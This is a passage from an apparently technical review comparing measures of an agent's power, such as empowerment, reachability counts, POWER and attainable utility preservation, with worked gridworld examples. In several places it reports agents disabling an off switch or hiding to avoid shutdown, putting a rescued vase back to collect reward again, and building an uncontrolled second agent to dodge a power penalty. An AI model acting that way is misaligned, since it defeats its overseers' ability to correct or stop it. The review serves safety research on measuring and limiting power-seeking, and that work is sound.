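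The second change is that Ji and colleagues stop the skill with probability 1 − γ at each step, rather than after exactly n steps. Potential empowerment is then the most information that skills could carry about the state where the run stops. This gives later states less weight, as discounting does for rewards. If the agent can go directly to any of k end states, its empowerment becomes γ log₂k, because with probability 1 − γ the run stops before the agent has moved.

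### Three objections from Turner and colleagues

Turner and colleagues argue that the fixed-horizon definition can misjudge an agent's control over its future, partly because n is chosen arbitrarily, without regard to the agent's discount factor. The choice of n can decide the result. With n = 1, an agent in a room with walls just beyond the neighboring squares scores the same as one in an open field. With n = 100 in the 10-by-10 maze, the agent can reach every square from every other, so all squares score log₂100, or 6.6 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. Differences in POWER between states also shrink as γ approaches 1, but at any γ below 1, POWER still depends on how long the agent takes to get somewhere.

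We can't always avoid choosing n by letting it grow without limit, because empowerment may not converge. One example is a hub with two side rooms, where the agent has to move at every step and each room leads only back to the hub. Empowerment at the hub is 1 bit when n is odd, because the agent can end up in either room, and 0 when n is even, because it always ends up back at the hub. POWER with uniform rewards, by contrast, converges to 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

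Two states can also have equal empowerment at every horizon while one gives more control over the path. In Turner and colleagues' example, the agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a final one. From one starting state, the choice of intermediate state also decides the final state, while from the other the agent can choose the two independently. With two intermediate and two final states, both starting states have an empowerment of 1 bit at every n. At γ = 1/2 with uniform rewards, POWER is 0.617 for the first starting state and 0.667 for the second, because only from the second can the agent always get both the intermediate and the final state it wants.

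The discounted, skill-based version deals with the first two of these problems. It can use the agent's own discount factor, and in the hub world it gives γ/(1 + γ) bits, which rises smoothly toward 1/2 as γ approaches 1. But it gives both starting states in the last example the same score, γ bits. The run stops at a single state, which reveals either the intermediate choice or the final one, so being able to make both choices independently doesn't raise the score.

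Turner and colleagues concede that measuring capacity between actions and whole trajectories might fix this. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use such a measure in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, with an agent that reacts to what it observes. In a deterministic world, this measure equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, so the two starting states score 1 and 2 bits.

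However, counting trajectories creates a new difficulty. An agent in a room with two squares, free to stay or switch at each step, has about a million possible trajectories over 20 steps. It therefore scores 20 bits, the same as an agent with one immediate, permanent choice among a million end states. With uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is 2/3 for the agent in the room and almost 1 for the agent choosing among end states. Such examples support Turner and colleagues, who prefer POWER for MDPs because it starts from the value the agent can obtain.

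### Empowerment as a radius

*The Geometry of Empowerment* gives the skill-based version a geometric meaning that doesn't depend on counting. A policy's state occupancy is the list of probabilities that its run stops in each state. The occupancies an agent can produce from a given starting state form a polytope, a flat-sided shape, inside the set of all probability distributions over states.

Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment is the radius of this shape:

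E(s₀) = min over q of max over p of KL(p‖q),

where p ranges over the reachable occupancies and q over all distributions. We look for the center q whose farthest reachable occupancy is as close as possible, with KL divergence as the distance. The example with the safe and risky actions shows the theorem at work. The algorithm ended with both actions 0.322 bits from the average result, and 0.322 bits was also the capacity. In general, the best skills all lie at the same distance from the center, at corners of the shape.

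A state has high empowerment when the agent's possible futures are far apart as probability distributions. This extends the older idea of counting reachable states to worlds with noise. Empowerment can also be stated in terms of how many attempts an agent needs, on average, to finish in a given state from the same start. The agent needs fewer attempts if it commits to a suitable skill than if it picks a skill at random each time, and empowerment is the average reduction in the logarithm of that number. If there are four routes down a hill, a random skill ends on a given route once in four attempts on average and the right skill does so every time, which is a fourfold reduction, or 2 bits.

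Ji and colleagues computed empowerment on an eight-by-eight grid divided into two halves by a wall with a single opening. When the opening was in the middle of the wall, empowerment was highest at the opening. When it was at the end of the wall, the centers of the two halves scored highest with a short horizon (γ = 0.5), and the opening scored highest with a long one (γ = 0.95). An agent at the end of the wall is mostly surrounded by walls, which limits its short-term options, but over a longer horizon it can commit to either half.

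In the key world, Blahut–Arimoto was run on the skills that best served 1,000 random reward functions from each starting state. The empowerment-seeking agent passed through the middle square on its way up, because that square is in the hallway, but it settled there only after it had the key.

This ranking comes entirely from distance. The agent can put the key down where it found it, so it can get from any state to any other, and a long-run count of reachable states would be the same everywhere. With the key, the agent is a few steps from the side rooms when it stands in the middle square. Without it, the agent must also make a trip up the hallway. POWER is also higher here when distances are shorter, so the two measures would probably agree, but Ji and colleagues did not compute POWER in this world. Their experiment shows that empowerment is higher in a state most people would call central,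 which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two measures.

### A lower bound on average reward

The result closest to POWER concerns an agent that learns some skills, then receives a goal and chooses the skill with the highest average reward. Ji and colleagues define J as the average of this highest reward over many random goals. Each goal gives every state a reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution over states. If b is uniform, the variance equals the number of states.

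For any finite world and any set of skills, they prove that

J(s₀) ≥ I(Z; S₊)/(c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where Z is the skill and S₊ is the state where the run stops. The information is in natural units here, of which 1 bit is about 0.69. The bound therefore guarantees an average best reward of about 0.34 for each bit.

The proof first shows that J must be large if the skills' occupancies are spread out. An agent with several skills can always do at least as well as the better of one skill and the average of them all. With normally distributed rewards, the size of that advantage depends on how far the skill's occupancy is from the average occupancy. The proof then shows that mutual information can be large only if the skills are spread out in this sense. The constant c comes from an inequality that relates the two kinds of distance.

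The table gives the bound for an agent that can go directly to any of k end states, excluding the time spent at the start.

| End states | Empowerment (bits) | J | Guaranteed minimum | POWER, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 0.69 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.87 | 1.14 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 25.1 | 2.28 | 0.990 |

The lower bound is 43% of the true value for two end states and 9% for a hundred. Ji and colleagues also found in their own experiments that the bound loosened as they added end states, and that it tightened as actions reached their targets more reliably. The bound is most informative when an agent has reliable control over a few outcomes.

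J differs from POWER in two main ways. The agent chooses from a set of skills, whereas for POWER it can use any policy. The rewards are normally distributed, and so unbounded, whereas Turner and colleagues assume bounded rewards. The first difference disappears if the skills include a best policy for every reward function. Since the rewards average zero, J is then exactly γ times what the POWER formula would give for the same normal distribution. Potential empowerment therefore gives a lower bound on a quantity closely related to POWER.

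The remaining difference affects the scale. In the table, J grows much faster than POWER, largely because the variance of the rewards increases with the number of states. Ji and colleagues chose this scaling so that splitting a state in two would leave the distribution of an agent's rewards unchanged, provided every skill divides its time equally between the two halves. This protects against distinctions the agent can't control, but it would not help with Dreamland, the network of harmless states in the critique of Turner and colleagues' theorems, because an agent there can choose which sheep to count.

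### More empowerment, less reward

We can't tell from a lower bound on J which of two states has the higher J. Ji and colleagues compare two states. From the first, the agent can reach either of two end states with certainty. From the second, it can aim at any of three end states, but it hits its target with probability 23/30 and lands in each of the others with probability 7/60. Empowerment is higher in the first state (1 bit versus 0.57 bits), but J is higher in the second (0.95 versus 0.80).

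This reversal depends on the scaling of the rewards, which have a variance of 2 for the pair and 3 for the trio. If both use the same reward distribution, the pair has slightly higher POWER. With uniform rewards, for instance, POWER is 0.667 for the pair and 0.663 for the trio. A small change makes the two measures disagree again. If the agent hits its target in the trio with probability 0.8, POWER is higher for the trio (0.675 versus 0.667), while empowerment is still higher for the pair (1 bit versus 0.66 bits). The measures disagree for any hit probability between about 0.78 and 0.90.

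Empowerment and average reward disagree because noise affects them differently. Average reward is linear in the probabilities, so an agent that misses a tenth of the time loses about a tenth of the benefit of aiming. The same misses make its skills harder to tell apart, so empowerment, which measures information, falls by a larger proportion. Empowerment therefore favors reliable control of a few outcomes over imperfect control of many. This bias may matter in practice, since Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment and a measure of goal attainment agreed on the best state only about half the time in random one-step worlds.

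### Smooth rewards in continuous spaces

The lower bound also fails when states form a continuum. Suppose an agent can choose where to stand, down to any fraction of a millimeter. Each position is a different state, so the choice can carry an unlimited amount of information. But for most goals, it hardly matters which position the agent picks.

Ji and colleagues quantify this with a world of K skills whose end states all lie within a distance ε of a single point. Its potential empowerment is γ log K. If the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the average rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. With a million end states inside a radius of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the agent has almost 20 bits of empowerment, but choosing the right skill can improve its reward by at most 0.002. With a continuum of such states, empowerment is infinite, but the limit on the difference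 in reward stays the same.

Researchers who compute empowerment for robots usually add noise to keep it finite. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, approximate the robot's dynamics as linear and add a small random disturbance to the final state. Their simulated one-legged hopper used the resulting score to recover from a fall and then stayed in a crouch, where it had more control than when fully upright. The approximation is evidently good enough to guide a robot, but the measured empowerment depends on how much noise the researchers choose to add. Reducing the noise tenfold adds about 3.3 bits for every direction the robot controls well.

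POWER can have the same problem if every position has its own independent reward. An experimenter can fix that by choosing a reward distribution in which nearby positions have similar rewards. Empowerment has no reward distribution to adjust, so which differences count depends on the noise.

### Uneven goals

The theorem also assumes that the goals treat all directions of change alike, apart from the scaling by b. If rewards vary more in some directions than in others, the guaranteed minimum shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation in the direction where they vary least. If they don't vary at all in some direction, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

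The true value of J can then also be zero, however large the empowerment. Ji and colleagues prove this by giving an agent K end states and rewards that vary only in ways its skills can't affect. For example, every end state can have the same reward. That shared reward may differ greatly from one goal to another, but the agent's choice of end state doesn't affect it.

Dreamland is such a case if the agent doesn't care which sheep it counts. Its 99 states give the agent 6.6 bits of empowerment, but its POWER there is no higher than after shutdown. An experimenter who expects this indifference can build it into the reward distribution for POWER. With empowerment, the experimenter can account for it only by choosing what the agent observes. For example, Salge and colleagues suggest using only a location sensor to make an agent concentrate on changing its location. Similarly, a sensor that gave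 the same reading for every sheep would reduce Dreamland's empowerment to zero.

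## What does a count of reachable states measure?

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so an experimenter could count the states without using information theory. The reachable set of a state is every state the agent can get to from it, and the plain count is the size of that set.

### Refining the count

On an open five-by-five grid, the plain count is 25 from every square, because the agent can walk from any square to any other. Limiting the number of moves makes the count depend on where the agent starts. Within two moves, it can reach 13 squares from the center and 6 from a corner, including the starting square. Within eight moves, it can reach all 25 from either, so the limit has to suit the size of the world.

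If actions have uncertain results, the experimenter also has to decide how likely the agent must be to reach a state for it to count as reachable. Suppose a door sticks, and each push has a 1/2 chance of getting the agent into the next room. The agent gets there within three moves with probability 0.875 and within four with probability 0.9375. With a threshold of 0.9, the room counts as reachable in four moves but not in three. With no limit on moves, the agent gets there with probability 1.

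Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used a weight instead of these cutoffs. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A run that never arrives contributes zero. At γᵣ = 0.9, a state five steps away has a reachability of 0.59, a state 20 steps away has 0.12, and the room behind the sticking door has 0.82. Adding up R(x; y) over every y gives a discounted count, which is 19.5 at the center of the open grid and 16.8 at a corner. At γᵣ = 1, R(x; y) is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y.

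The reachability of y from itself, R(y; y), is 1. From any other state, R is γᵣ times the highest expected reachability of y after one move. Computing R this way is value iteration for an agent whose only goal is to reach y, so with random transitions, the discounted count requires solving one planning problem for each target state.

### Loss compared with a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues wanted agents to finish their tasks without side effects such as breaking a vase. Earlier methods penalized an agent for making its starting state harder to reach. After any irreversible action, that penalty is already at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead measures the average loss over all states:

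d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where s is the agent's current state, s′ is the baseline state used for comparison, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state y.

In one worked example, an agent can break either of two vases, which makes four possible states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two: its current state and the one with both vases broken. With γᵣ = 1, its loss is 1/2, because it can no longer reach two of the four states.

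If the baseline is instead the state where only the second vase is broken, the agent can reach two states from there as well, so the plain count shows no difference. Relative reachability is 1/4, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the first vase is intact, and in the formula gains elsewhere don't cancel that loss. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about empowerment. An agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase may keep the same empowerment while destroying the vase.

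Relative reachability counts only losses, so it is an incomplete measure of power. An agent that makes a thousand new states reachable and loses none scores zero. Swapping s and s′ in the formula gives the average gain, and the gain minus the loss equals the change in average reachability. An experimenter who reports both the gain and the loss can distinguish an agent that traded some options for others from one that gained none.

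### The gridworld tests

The 2018 experiments used agents that learned by trial and error and kept a table of how good each action was in each state. Each agent received its task reward minus β times a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues scored the trained agents from 0 for the undesired behavior to 1 for the desired behavior, and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

In the box world, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right. The agent can later push it back, but then ends up on the other side of the box. Neither path lets the agent return to the exact starting state, so agents with the older penalty took the short path and scored 0. Agents with no penalty did the same. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1, because pushing the box into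 the corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it to the right.

A second world has a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry human. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents penalized for losing reachability relative to the starting state scored 0. They knocked the sushi off the belt because a state with uneaten sushi is unreachable once the human has eaten it. Agents left the sushi alone when the baseline was instead what would have happened if they had done nothing.

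That baseline caused a problem in another conveyor belt environment, where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the end and break. With discounted reachability, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

These results show that a suitable penalty can produce the desired behavior, but they are weaker evidence that a designer would find such a penalty. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure of desired behavior hidden from the agent. They also estimated reachability from the agent's own experience, assuming at first that no state leads to any other and adding routes as the agent found them. Their count therefore covers only the routes the agent has discovered, much as Turner and colleagues' variant of POWER covers only the policies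 an agent knows about.

In another test, which bears directly on power, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the do-nothing baseline, agents penalized only for losses in reachability disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gains did not.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derived a similar measure in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, from the idea that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else. After its current task, the agent might be asked to reach a new state, with every state equally likely. Its extra reward is proportional to how well it could do this on average, which is the average discounted reachability of all states.

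An agent with this reward tends to keep its options open. In one example, the agent can stay in the first of two states or move permanently to the second. With no other reward and γ = 0.95, it should stay unless the second state is at least 20 times as likely as the first to be the future goal.

To stop agents from interfering with events they did not cause, Krakovna and colleagues added an imaginary reference agent, which starts the future task from the state that doing nothing would have led to. The real agent gets credit for a goal only once both agents have reached it. In a deterministic world, if the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the credit is γ raised to the larger of n and n′, and the incentives are the same as with relative reachability. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of such measures, Naiff and Goel rewrite this credit as γ^n′ × γ^max(n − n′,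 0). The first factor makes a delay matter less when the goal is already far from the reference agent. At γ = 0.9, a five-step delay reduces the credit by 0.41 if the reference agent is already at the goal and by 0.05 if it is 20 steps away.

The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode after training. In this version of the vase world, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In the coin world, the agent collects two coins and can get two boxes stuck along the way.

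| Extra reward | Sushi removed | Vase | Box | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The third row is the most relevant to power-seeking. An agent rewarded for how many states it could reach, without any constraint, took the human's food in every episode. In a larger coin world with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but the neural network version ran and averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

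### The case for counting

Economists arrived at counting from a different direction. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them ranks higher.

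They proved that the only consistent ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders menus by their number of options. For example, the menus {a, b} and {c, d} must rank equally. The first axiom ranks {a} equal to {c}, and adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {b, c}. Likewise, {b} equals {d}, and adding c to both makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. The same method works for larger menus of equal size. The second axiom then ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

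Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive". Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traced it mainly to the first axiom. He replaced the other two with milder versions and found that the only rankings that satisfied all three axioms count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. The first axiom makes sense if we know nothing about the options, but it is hard to defend if we know that one of them is much better than another.

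The standard objection is that the count treats nearly identical options as fully distinct. By the axioms, a commuter who can choose between a train and a red car has exactly as much freedom as one who can choose between a red car and an otherwise identical blue one. With no train and a hundred cars that differ only in color, the count would be 100.

*Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012), a survey of this literature, describes two repairs. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting options into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to one another, then counting the groups. Klemisch-Ahlert treated options as points in space and gave no credit for a new option that lies inside the shape the others span. This second method suits an agent whose goal is always to go as far as possible in some direction, since it never needs an option in the middle. Both methods require someone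 to decide which differences between options matter.

### When the count agrees with POWER

Foster also shows how averaging over goals can lead to a count. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have any possible ranking of the options, and an option's value is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. Ranking menus by the expected value of their best option then gives the same order as ranking them by size. With N options in total and no ties, the best option in a menu of k has an expected value of (N + 1) × k/(k + 1), which is N + 1 times the POWER of an agent with k permanent end states and independent uniform rewards.

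The count therefore ranks states in the same order as POWER when the world is deterministic, the agent can stay in each counted state, the goals are spread evenly over those states, and the agent is far-sighted enough that distance hardly matters.

Even then, the count and POWER agree only on the order of the states. Suppose one action leads to a state with four end states, and another leads with equal probability to a state with one end state or a state with nine. The second action has the higher average count (5 versus 4) but the lower average POWER (0.70 versus 0.80). An experimenter who averages counts over many runs can therefore rank two agents in the wrong order.

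### States reached only by chance

If the wind blows an agent into one of four rooms at random, a plain count of reachable states is four, even though the agent can't control which room it ends up in.

A probability threshold above 1/4 removes those rooms, but no threshold works everywhere. Compare three agents, each of which ends up permanently in one of several states:

| End states | Chance of hitting the target | POWER, uniform rewards | Sum of best probabilities |
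|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 3 | 23/30 | 0.663 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.727 | 6 |

When an agent misses, it is equally likely to land in any of the other end states. The threshold has to be above 0.767 to rank the agent with three end states below the one with two, as POWER does. It has to be 0.6 or lower to rank the agent with ten end states above the one with two.

Undiscounted reachability allows a better measure, which adds up the agent's highest probability of reaching each end state. The windblown agent then scores 4 × 1/4 = 1, the same as an agent in a dead end. The sum still puts the agents with two and three end states in the wrong order, but their POWER is nearly equal.

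### States passed through but not held

An agent that enters a one-way corridor of 99 squares followed by a dead end will visit 100 states and has no choices to make. Its POWER with independent uniform rewards is 1/2, the same as after shutdown, while an agent that can choose between two permanent end states has a POWER of 2/3. Yet the corridor scores far higher than the choice on the plain count of reachable states, and also on the discounted count when γᵣ is close to 1.

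The left room in the environment of Turner and colleagues, where the agent can't stay in the upper position, is a milder case of this problem. They avoid the problem in their theorems by treating an option as a whole pattern of visits, meaning the discounted time the agent spends in each state. From the lower left position, the agent can stay put or go back and forth, which gives two patterns. In the right room, it can also move to the other position and stay there, which gives a third.

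An appendix to the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues offers a simpler repair, although they designed it for worlds so large that an agent may never reach an exact target. They score each target y by how close to it the agent can stay over time:

max over π of Σ (1 − γᵣ)γᵣᵗ E[exp(−δ(sₜ, y))],

where sₜ is the agent's state after t steps, δ is a distance between states, and the sum runs over all steps t from 0. If only the exact state counts as close, this is the largest discounted share of its time that the agent can spend in y. They prove that it then equals ordinary reachability, but the proof assumes that the agent can stay in y once it arrives.

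Where the agent can't stay, the time-based score follows POWER more closely. In the corridor, the shares for all 100 states add up to exactly 1, as they do for any agent with no choices. With γᵣ close to 1, they add up to about 1.5 in the left room and 2 in the right.

Whether passing through a state should count depends on the goal. A courier needs to visit an address only once, and ordinary reachability is the better measure for goals like that.

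### States that differ in irrelevant detail

Near-duplicates like the cars occur in any state description. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left into a closed room or right into a hall with three closed rooms off it. The room on the left has a lamp that the agent can set to any of ten colors. If a state records only the agent's position, there is one end state on the left and three on the right. If it also records the lamp's color, there are ten on the left and still three on the right. Recording the color reverses the ranking of left and right, although the world is the same.

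The ranking by POWER with independent rewards also reverses, from 1/2 against 3/4 to 10/11 against 3/4. The experimenter can prevent this by giving all ten lamp colors the same reward, as with the sheep in Dreamland. With a plain count, the experimenter has to leave the lamp out of the state or group its colors together.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback. A weight of 1/10 for each color would make the lamp room count once. Choosing these weights requires judging which goals matter, as does choosing a reward distribution for POWER.

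## How do attainable-utility measures score power?

To use an attainable-utility measure, an experimenter chooses some goals and then calculates how well the agent could do at each one. Choosing the goals settles in advance which states matter, whereas an experimenter who counts reachable states has to decide that afterwards.

### One value for each goal

Attainable utility is the best value an agent could achieve from a state for a given reward function. For example, an agent whose goal is to stand at the exit might receive a reward of 1 for each step it spends there and 0 for every other step. If the exit is n steps away and the agent can stay there, its attainable utility is γⁿ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and the exit three steps away, this is about 7.3.

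We can learn little about power from one such value, because an agent locked in a room that contains the exit would score just as well. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) therefore gave their agents a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside the real task. Each function yields one number, and together the numbers form a vector describing the agent's situation. For an agent three steps from the exit, five from the crowbar and six from the far corner, the vector is (7.3, 5.9, 5.3).

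To get POWER from this vector, we normalize the values as before, here by multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, and take the mean. The three values become 0.81, 0.66 and 0.59, with a mean of 0.69. This is the agent's POWER if its goal is equally likely to be any of the three. If the goals are random draws from a broader reward distribution, the mean is an estimate of POWER for that distribution, and sampling more goals makes the estimate more precise.

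*Conservative Agency* drew its auxiliary goals at random in this way. Each goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agents learned values for 30 goals by default. Those values would have served as a small-sample estimate of POWER, but the paper used them for another purpose.

Sampling 30 goals gives only a rough estimate of POWER. An agent that can choose between two permanent end states has a POWER of 0.667, and one that can also choose a third has a POWER of 0.750. If we draw 30 goals separately for each agent, the standard error of the difference is 0.056, so noise could easily hide the true difference of 0.083. If we use the same 30 goals for both, the standard error falls to 0.030.

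### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues wanted to limit the damage from a badly specified reward function. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward, correcting the reward later won't repair the equipment. The designers don't know what the correct reward function is, but an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals can probably still pursue the correct one.

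Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), compares each action with doing nothing. Let Q_R(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for the reward function R, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)|,

where the sum runs over the auxiliary reward functions. The agent then maximizes its task reward minus λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s). The scale is usually the sum of the values Q_R(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

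AUP and estimates of POWER use the same values but combine them differently. The table shows how three hypothetical actions affect two auxiliary goals.

| Action | Change for the exit goal | Change for the crowbar goal | AUP penalty | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a gate between two areas | +2 | +2 | 4 | +2 |
| Move the gate from one path to the other | +2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Lock the gate and lose the key | −2 | −2 | 4 | −2 |

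The penalty is 4 in all three rows, although the agent gains power in the first, trades one ability for another in the second and loses power in the third. The penalty measures change relative to inaction, not how much power the agent has, so it is zero for an agent that already has enormous power and does not change that power.

The two uses are still related. If we drop the absolute-value signs from the penalty and average over many sampled goals, a positive result means that the action leads to more POWER than doing nothing, provided every state has the same expected reward. Turner and colleagues' 2021 paper defines a power-seeking action this way, with inaction as the alternative. An average can't change by more than the average absolute change, so a small penalty guarantees that POWER is close to its level after doing nothing, but a large penalty doesn't show whether POWER rose or fell.

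Penalizing gains as well as losses helps discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that people will shut it down if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would raise its attainable utility for nearly every goal compared with being off. A penalty for losses alone would not apply to this increase, but the absolute-change penalty does.

### The 2019 gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small worlds, each with one tempting side effect:

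- *Options:* the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner for good.
- *Damage:* a human paces back and forth across the agent's path.
- *Correction:* people will switch the agent off unless it disables a switch within two steps.
- *Offset:* the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, and may then put it back.
- *Interference:* a pallet is on its way to a human, and the agent can block it.

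Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The agent saw a reward of 1 for completing its task, while the experimenters recorded a hidden penalty of 2 for the side effect. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
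| AUP, learning without a model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, penalizing only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Relative reachability, the penalty proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, failed in two of the five worlds. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it also penalized gains and compared each action with inaction at the same step, so they did not take the failures as evidence against counting states. The table is therefore better evidence about baselines and absolute values than about whether random goals are better than single states.

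Attainable utility includes everything the agent could still do, so it barely changes when the agent uses an ability it already had. This is why the model-free agent failed in *Correction*. An agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the next, so its attainable utility for staying on is almost as high as if it had acted at once. In the paper's example, disabling the switch immediately adds at most 1 to the penalty, while staying on forever is worth 250 with a discount factor of 0.996. The planning agent succeeded because it compared the outcome of disabling the switch and then doing nothing with the outcome of doing nothing throughout, and it ended up switched off only in the second.

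The results also varied with the discount factor and λ. With low discount factors, the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so every movement brought a large penalty. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equaled the scale and the total reward was 1 − λ, which is negative.

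Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect in *Options*. Turner and colleagues inferred that the optimal values for different goals are correlated, since otherwise they would have needed a huge number of random goals to find one resembling "don't have side effects". The same correlation helps in estimating POWER, because a few goals can reveal a large loss of options, but it doesn't help much in finding the small differences between neighboring squares of a maze. Later work applied AUP to SafeLife, a much larger grid game.

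In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list three limits of the original AUP method: it requires the optimal values for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and has no formal guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable. Only the first limit affects AUP's vector as a measure of power, and it also affects estimates of POWER. The other two concern AUP as a method of control.

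Overman and Bayati allow any set of scores in place of optimal values, such as ratings from smaller language models. They adjust λ after each action, raising it when something goes wrong and lowering it otherwise. This makes the method practical for large systems, but a sum of changes in such ratings no longer measures what an agent could achieve.

### The value-difference family

Krakovna and colleagues showed that relative reachability and AUP are two cases of one formula:

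d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and x runs over the goals. Vₓ is the attainable value for goal x, wₓ is the goal's weight, and f determines how gains and losses count. A positive difference inside the brackets means the agent is less able to achieve goal x than in the baseline state.

| Measure | Goals | What f does with each difference |
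|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Reaching each single state | Keeps losses and sets gains to zero |
| AUP | Any chosen reward functions | Takes the absolute value |
| Change in average attainable utility | Any chosen or sampled reward functions | Leaves it unchanged |

An experimenter can choose f separately from the goals, and so can also apply the absolute value to reachability or count only losses in attainable utility. The measure tracks POWER only when f leaves the difference unchanged.

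Reachability is a special case of attainable utility only if each goal gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent cannot reach that state again later in the episode. If the agent could reach it again, it would collect the reward on every visit. A state it could stay in would then be worth more than one it could only pass through, although reachability treats them alike.

Single-state goals also change how quickly power grows with the number of options. Suppose a far-sighted agent can choose among k of the N end states in a world. If its goal rewards a single end state, it succeeds only if that state is one of the k, so its average success is k/N and each extra end state adds the same amount. With independent uniform rewards, each extra end state adds less POWER than the one before, because the agent can usually find a good substitute among the states already available.

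Naiff and Goel point out that all of these measures score only one agent's abilities. If that agent builds a second agent that it does not control, the score leaves out whatever the second agent can do. The original agent can therefore use this loophole to avoid a penalty on gains in power. A penalty on losses has no such loophole, because the original agent must still keep its own abilities. An experimenter who measures only the original agent would also miss the transfer of power.

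### Adding up the chances of success

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine reachability with attainable utility. Their work revises a measure from the 2025 paper *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, in which a robot learned to fetch a key for a human. A goal is now a set of states, such as every state in which the agent holds the crowbar. Goal-attainment capability, C, is defined step by step:

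- It is 1 if the current state already satisfies the goal.
- It is 0 if the run has ended without satisfying the goal.
- Otherwise, it is γ times the expected capability after the next step.

The capability C is therefore the discounted probability that an agent pursuing the goal would reach it. If the agent is certain to reach the goal in n steps, C is γⁿ. Unlike a general reward function, such a goal always has a value between 0 and 1, so no single goal can dominate the total just because its rewards are large.

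The power of an agent in state s is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ,

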